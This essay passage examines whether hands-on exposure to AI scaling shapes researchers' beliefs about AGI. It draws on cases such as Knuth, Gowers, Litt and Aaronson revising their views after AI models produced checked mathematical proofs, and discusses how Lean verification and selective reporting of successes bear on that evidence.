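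Regular use is the most common kind of exposure, and its effect on a person's opinion of AI depends on their skill. In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist who writes a newsletter about AI failures describes giving two of his open problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. It made partial progress but solved neither. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell, a theorist from a different specialty, then suggested to the same model that it try to prove the first problem NP-hard, and it found a solution on the first attempt after nearly an hour. The other problem remained unsolved. The two men would have formed different opinions of the same system if each had relied only on his own attempts.

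People who use successive products also learn little about scaling itself. Between 2023 and 2026, companies made models larger, but they also trained them by trial and reward on problems with checkable answers, and let them write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Users can't separate the effects of these changes, because only people who train models can vary one at a time. A theorist impressed by the 2026 systems has learned that AI improved quickly, but not that size caused the improvement or that more size would be enough for AGI.

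### Why insiders' optimism is weak evidence

AI company staff seem more optimistic about deep learning than most academics, although there is little survey evidence that their timelines differ. Even a large difference would not show that exposure to scaling caused it, because people who are already optimistic may be more likely to join AI companies.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 new PhDs believe that scaling will produce AGI. A quarter of the believers join an AI company, but only 5% of the others do. The companies gain 75 believers and 35 others, so 68% of their recruits are believers, compared with 25% of the PhDs who stay outside. This gap of 43 percentage points exists before any of the recruits has trained a model there.

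The best-known converts among theorists fit this order of events. Aaronson changed his mind during the pandemic and then took a job at OpenAI. Bubeck published his opinion of GPT-4 before he moved to the company. Both had seen impressive results before they changed their minds, but working at OpenAI did not change them. Doubters may also leave sooner than believers, which would widen the gap over time.

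Another problem is that many insiders own shares whose value depends on continued progress. They may also know things that outsiders don't, and researchers can't tell from a survey whether insiders' confidence comes from that knowledge or from their financial stake.

A better comparison would use people who gained access without seeking it. For example, when an AI company buys a software firm, the firm's engineers start working beside people who train large models. If their opinions changed more than those of engineers at similar firms that were not acquired, exposure would be a likely cause. Owning shares in the AI company could also change their opinions, so the comparison would have to account for that, perhaps by including engineers whom the buyer paid entirely in cash.

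### The certainty trough

Under the exposure hypothesis, confidence should rise steadily with closeness to a technology. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) calls this expectation an oversimplification. One of his subjects was ballistic missile guidance. People who produce knowledge about such a system know which measurements are shaky, so they have doubts. Committed users who did not produce this knowledge tend to accept the official figures. People who feel alienated from the program, or who are committed to a rival technology, doubt it most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed users form the trough.

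The table shows what each account would lead us to expect about deep learning.

| Group | Steady effect of exposure | Certainty trough |
|---|---|---|
| People who train large models | Least skeptical | Fairly uncertain |
| Committed users, such as engineers who build products on these models | In between | Most confident |
| Theorists committed to other methods | Most skeptical | Most uncertain |

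Both accounts imply that theorists will be more skeptical than everyone else, so a survey that found this would not help to choose between the accounts. The useful comparison is between people who train models and people who build on them, but no survey in the earlier sections separates these groups. The usual category of "applied practitioner" includes both.

MacKenzie's trough also concerns a slightly different belief, which is whether current technology is reliable. Forecasts of AGI depend more on how much people expect the technology to improve. An engineer may be unsure whether today's model is reliable and still be confident that the next one will be much better.

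Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modelers and the atmospheric scientists around them, and found that the pattern was too simple for climate models. Producers were hard to tell from users because people at several sites built parts of the models. Modelers were also sometimes worse than some users at identifying their own models' shortcomings. The same could be true in AI, where engineers who train models also use them every day to write code, and one person may know the training data well but the network design hardly at all. A theorist who tests a model on problems from their own field might find faults that its builders have missed.

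### Doubters with plenty of exposure

Some prominent skeptics have had more contact with deep learning than almost anyone. LeCun helped invent modern neural networks for images and spent more than a decade at Meta before leaving in late 2025 to start a company. Meta trained the Llama language models while he was there, though separate product teams built the later versions. LeCun argues that a system trained mainly to predict words learns how people describe the world, but not enough about how the world behaves. He wants networks to learn largely from video and other sensory data, and to predict what happens next in an abstract form that leaves out unpredictable detail, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. The system could then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

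Sutton differs from other skeptics in that he believes strongly in computation. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods that use growing computation eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Supporters of large language models often cite it, but Sutton thinks these models also depend on human knowledge, since they learn to imitate what people have written. He argues that they have no goal of their own in the world and don't keep learning from the results of their actions after release. He expects greater intelligence from systems that learn mainly from their own experience.

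Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist while it developed its GPT models, said in late 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research, in which larger versions of current methods would not be enough. A defender of the exposure hypothesis can't attribute his doubts to a lack of experience training the largest language models, as they could for the other two men, who haven't spent recent years doing that work.

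All three doubt that scaling current methods is sufficient, but none of them rules out machines with human-level intelligence. Their doubts don't come from preferring proofs to experiments. Each also works on the alternative he recommends, so self-interest is no easier to exclude for them than for optimists at AI companies. Three exceptions cannot refute a hypothesis about averages, but they do show that people with extensive exposure to scaling can have informed doubts that it is sufficient.

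### Knuth in 2023 and 2026

Comparing the same person's views at different times avoids some of these difficulties. Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming* and helped found the mathematical analysis of algorithms, has left an unusually clear record of his views.

In April 2023, Knuth (2023) wrote 20 questions and had a graduate student put them to ChatGPT. He thought the prose was better than 99% of what people write. But one answer described a made-up chapter structure for a novel, with 51 chapters instead of 77. Another put the sun directly overhead in a Japanese city too far north for that to happen, and a third failed to account for the stock market being closed on Saturdays. Knuth was struck by how believable the confident tone made the errors. He decided to leave such research to others and work on things that were "authentic and trustworthy". The following month,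 Stephen Wolfram gave one of Knuth's programming questions to GPT-4, and Knuth judged the answer the best possible.

His next account concerns a problem he had worked on for several weeks. In a cube of m³ cells, three one-way steps lead out of each cell, one along each axis, and a step off one side leads back in on the opposite side. The task is to divide all the steps among three closed tours, each visiting every cell exactly once. For m = 3, this means dividing 81 steps into three tours of 27.

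In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) explains that he had solved the case m = 3 and that his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16. Nobody had a general method. Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. After 31 rounds of exploration, which took about an hour, Claude produced a program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers then tested it for every odd m up to 101, and it worked each time.

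The resulting rule is short. Label each cell (i, j, k), with coordinates from 0 to m − 1, and let s be the remainder when m divides i + j + k. One of the tours chooses its next step like this, where raising a coordinate from m − 1 returns it to 0:

| Value of s | Next step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Raise i if j = m − 1, otherwise raise k |
| Between 0 and m − 1 | Raise k if i = m − 1, otherwise raise j |
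| m − 1 | Raise k if i = 0, otherwise raise j |

For m = 3, the tour begins 022, 002, 000, 001. At 022 the coordinates add up to 4, so s is 1 and the rule raises j from 2 to 0.

Testing 50 values of m doesn't prove that the rule works for the others, so Knuth wrote a proof himself. The tour in the table visits every cell with one value of i before moving to the next value. While i is 0, k increases by 2 between one cell with s = 0 and the next. Steps of 2 eventually reach every value of k if m is odd but only half of them if m is even, so this argument fails for even m. The other two tours follow different rules, and Knuth outlined separate arguments for them in an appendix. Kim Morrison, who works on the proof system Lean, soon translated Knuth's proof into a form that a computer could check.

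During the search, Stappers had to restart Claude after errors and repeatedly remind it to record its progress. When he asked it to continue with even values of m, it got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its test programs correctly. Other people using other models settled the even case within days. GPT-5.3-codex wrote a program for even values of m from 8 upward, and GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof that the program always works. Knuth called the paper "apparently flawless", and the person who requested it said he had not edited it.

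Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" and praised a dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving. He didn't say what his new opinions were, and made no forecast of AGI.

This is good evidence that Knuth, a skeptical theorist, changed his estimate of what AI can do. It is weaker evidence that regular use caused the change, because other people operated the system on both occasions. The tests were also very different, since he asked about trivia, puzzles and recipes in 2023, while the 2026 problem came from his own research. His opinion may have changed because the systems had improved, because the test mattered more to him, or both. The case has one advantage over insiders' opinions, because Stappers decided to run the test and Knuth did not get this exposure by choosing to work with AI.

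### Other researchers who changed their minds

In July 2025, just after AI systems had done very well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt warned against reading too much into recent progress (quoted in Willison, 2025). He observed that good research takes months or years, unlike a competition, and listed likely obstacles, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data.

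Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a harder test, the First Proof challenge of February 2026. Entrants had a week to have their models solve ten research questions, which the organizers had picked because the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. Litt then wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer". This was a large change of emphasis but not a complete reversal, since he had said in 2025 that the obstacles might soon disappear.

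On 8 May 2026, Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, wrote in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) that he had made a "fairly large revision" to his assessment of language models' mathematical abilities. According to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*, the model significantly improved a known bound in number theory, and Gowers said he had made no mathematical contribution himself. One of the junior researchers involved called the model's key idea completely original.

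Gowers was more restrained about the result's overall level. He compared it to a reasonable chapter in a doctoral thesis on combinatorics and said that experts would not consider it amazing. Olle Häggström, a probability theorist who reproduces this passage in *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, had suggested in March 2023 that an AI writing a passable mathematics dissertation without help would be an important milestone. He thought the new result came very close. His comparison is useful because he chose the milestone three years before the result, so he could not have adjusted it to fit.

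By August, Gowers was emphasizing a limit of AI's results in mathematics. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* describes his argument that the best-known results disproved a general claim by finding a case where it fails. A system searching for a counterexample can make many guesses and needs only one to succeed, whereas a proof has to cover every case. So a person can revise their opinion upward in May and still publish a careful criticism in August.

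Aaronson uses AI regularly and has repeatedly revised his views on it. In September 2025 he described, in *The QMA Singularity*, his first paper in which AI had supplied a key technical step. He and a colleague had proved a limit on how far a standard kind of method can reduce one source of error when a quantum computer checks solutions to a certain class of problems. GPT-5's early suggestions were wrong, and he had to explain why before it gave him something better. In the same post, he judged that AI "almost certainly" could not yet write a whole research paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison, 2025). The 14-page paper that impressed Knuth appeared about six months later.

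In May 2026, Aaronson reported in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that GPT-5.5 Pro had solved a central problem of discrete geometry that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Aaronson's assessments of AI rose as the systems improved, as the exposure hypothesis predicts. But he had given up his doubts about AI by 2022, so these later revisions mostly concern how soon it would transform his own field.

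Some people who examined the new results were unimpressed. In August 2026, Aaronson singled out OpenAI's new lower bound on the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the permanent, which resembles the determinant of a matrix but has no minus signs. Two commenters on his blog who knew the area objected that the proof applied decades-old methods and that stronger bounds already existed for other polynomials. One regretted losing a good student project. The other accused OpenAI of playing down earlier work, but granted that a machine doing this would have been science fiction a year before. Aaronson asked why, if the step was so easy, no one had improved the bound for the permanent in decades.

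There is the least evidence about verification researchers. Morrison's check of Knuth's proof shows that people in the Lean community work with results from AI, but Morrison was not commenting on AGI. Sifakis expressed much the same doubts about machine learning in talks in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the talks don't show how much he had used the systems. No verification researcher seems to have published a dated account, like Knuth's, of doubting deep learning, testing a strong system and then changing their mind.

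### Machine-written proofs and who checked them

By late 2026, AI systems were producing proofs faster than people could read them. Goldberg reported on 7 October that OpenAI had released manuscripts with claimed solutions to 372 major mathematical problems. Readers need to know how a proof has been checked, and a claim from the company that built the system is not an independent check.

The strongest mechanical check uses a system such as Lean. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then verifies that each step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. The kernel cannot check that the formal theorem means what the author intended, so a person still has to read the definitions and the statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

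The most prominent result in the October collection was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Suppose some choice of values satisfies 99% of a long list of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in arithmetic that returns to 0 after p − 1, as a clock does. According to the conjecture, finding values that satisfy even 1% of the equations is NP-hard for large enough p. If this is true and P ≠ NP, known methods for approximately solving many practical problems are already the best possible.

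Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent weeks trying to understand this proof. She had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. OpenAI supplied a Lean version, but she found its written account not especially readable for mathematicians. She studied the proof with Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, several other experts and GPT-6 Astra. In November she gave a three-hour public lecture that explained the proof's new error-correcting code but did not reach the final part of the analysis.

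Aaronson also reports a proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Under the conjecture, if a polynomial of degree d takes values between 0 and 1 on strings of bits, and its value varies enough from string to string, then at least one bit has a substantial influence on it, however long the strings are. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved that some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, using its own software with an internal Claude model. Aaronson doesn't know how much each contributed.

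He announced the proof before he understood it. He believed it anyway, because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had read and understood it. Four of them had already written an exposition.

| Result | When reported | System | Checking reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knuth's tours, odd m | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 found the construction | Knuth proved it by hand, and Morrison checked the proof in Lean |
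| Knuth's tours, even m | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro wrote the proof | Knuth found no apparent flaw, but mentions no formal check |
| Yuen's problem on repeated quantum games | August 2026 | Internal OpenAI model | Yuen presumed it correct because of a reported Lean version |
| Unique Games Conjecture | October 2026 | OpenAI model | Lean version from OpenAI, and close study by outside experts |
| Faster algorithm for 3SAT | October 2026 | OpenAI model | Aaronson mentions no check |
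| Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture | November 2026 | Internal Claude model with a startup's software | Lean certificate, and outside experts who understood the proof |

The result on 3SAT, a standard problem in logic, needs the most caution. According to Aaronson, it refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that every algorithm for 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. The new algorithm's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), slightly slower than the hypothesis allows. Since many other theorems assume the hypothesis, an error here would mislead more people than an error in an isolated result.

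### Why a checked proof may persuade sooner than a benchmark

Theorists have several reasons to trust a proof more than a test score. A model can score well on a benchmark because it saw similar questions in training, whereas an open problem has no published answer to copy. But sometimes a problem that people think is open has already been solved. Gowers recalls that many early AI "solutions" to problems posed by Erdős were answers found in the existing literature.

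A proof also meets the standard that theorists apply to one another. They may not care whether a model answers 80% or 90% of a set of questions, but they know how hard it is to settle a problem that their colleagues have failed to solve for years. Litt's two statements fit this explanation, since he was cautious after the success at the Olympiad but impressed by the success on research questions seven months later.

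Verification researchers have a further reason, because checking makes unreliability matter less. Suppose a model produces a correct proof in only one of 100 attempts. Without a checker, someone would have to read about 100 proofs to find a correct one. Lean can reject the 99 failures automatically, so the user pays only for the extra computation. A skeptic who considers language models unreliable can therefore accept such a proof without changing that opinion.

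How much a proof should change someone's mind depends on how many attempts came before it. A theorist might be 80% sure that models can only recombine familiar ideas. She thinks such a model would have a 1% chance of solving a certain problem, and a more capable one a 20% chance. If a model solves it, the odds for her skeptical view fall from 4 to 1 in favor to 5 to 1 against, or about 17%, because success was 20 times as likely on the other view.

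Now suppose a company tried 100 similar problems and announced only that it had solved at least one. Even the weaker model would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100), and the stronger one would almost certainly have one. The announcement is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the other view is right, and her confidence falls only to about 72%.

Companies rarely publish a complete list of their failures. Aaronson assumed that OpenAI had tried to prove his conjecture, so he was surprised that the October collection did not include a proof. First Proof is more informative about failures because its organizers fixed the ten questions in advance. A long list of important successes can still be strong evidence, since a weak model would be unlikely to produce many of them no matter how many times it was run.

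This explanation combines exposure with tradition. Theorists may have been slow to change their minds because their schools of thought taught them to discount test scores, then quick to do so once systems produced the kind of evidence those schools respect. A study could separate the two effects by randomly assigning skeptical theorists to see either benchmark scores or a checked proof in their own field. If only the proof changed opinions, the kind of evidence would matter more than the amount of exposure.

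Even a valid proof may leave some theorists dissatisfied. O'Donnell's prompt solved an open problem, but the problem's owner had difficulty following the more than seven pages of mathematics. Moshkovitz and her colleagues had to reconstruct the ideas behind the Unique Games proof. Lean establishes that a theorem is true, but people who want to know why still have to work that out.

### Useful in mathematics or generally intelligent

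Most of these researchers revised their opinion of what AI can do in mathematics, which is a narrower question than whether deep learning will reach AGI. Knuth wrote about deduction and problem solving, and Gowers about mathematical ability. Goldberg is concerned that AI threatens the institutions through which people learn and understand mathematics. Litt's comparison with the computer is broader, but a technology could be more important than the computer without matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

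Aaronson comes closest to a general claim. He wrote in August 2026 that AI would soon do most of what people expected from him better than he could, and he had been using GPT-5.6 Pro as a therapist as well as following its mathematics. Several of these results came from general-purpose models that also write software and give advice. The same results from a system built only to prove theorems would be little evidence of general intelligence. Many people had also regarded original mathematics as a test of abstract reasoning, an ability skeptics said deep learning lacked.

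However, mathematics suits current training methods unusually well. A computer can often check an answer and reward the model if it is correct, which is much harder to do when the task is running a business, raising a child or judging a political compromise. Litt listed unclear rewards among the obstacles, and success in a field with clear rewards doesn't show that this obstacle has been overcome. Mathematics also requires no physical skill, and a failed attempt at a proof does no damage.

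The main objections from doubters exposed to scaling survive for the same reason. LeCun is concerned with understanding the physical world, which a proof about polynomials doesn't test. Sutton wants systems that learn from the results of their own actions. Training by trial and reward on checkable problems is a step in that direction, so its success could count partly in his favor. Either man could accept every result in the table of proofs without expecting larger language models to become AGI.
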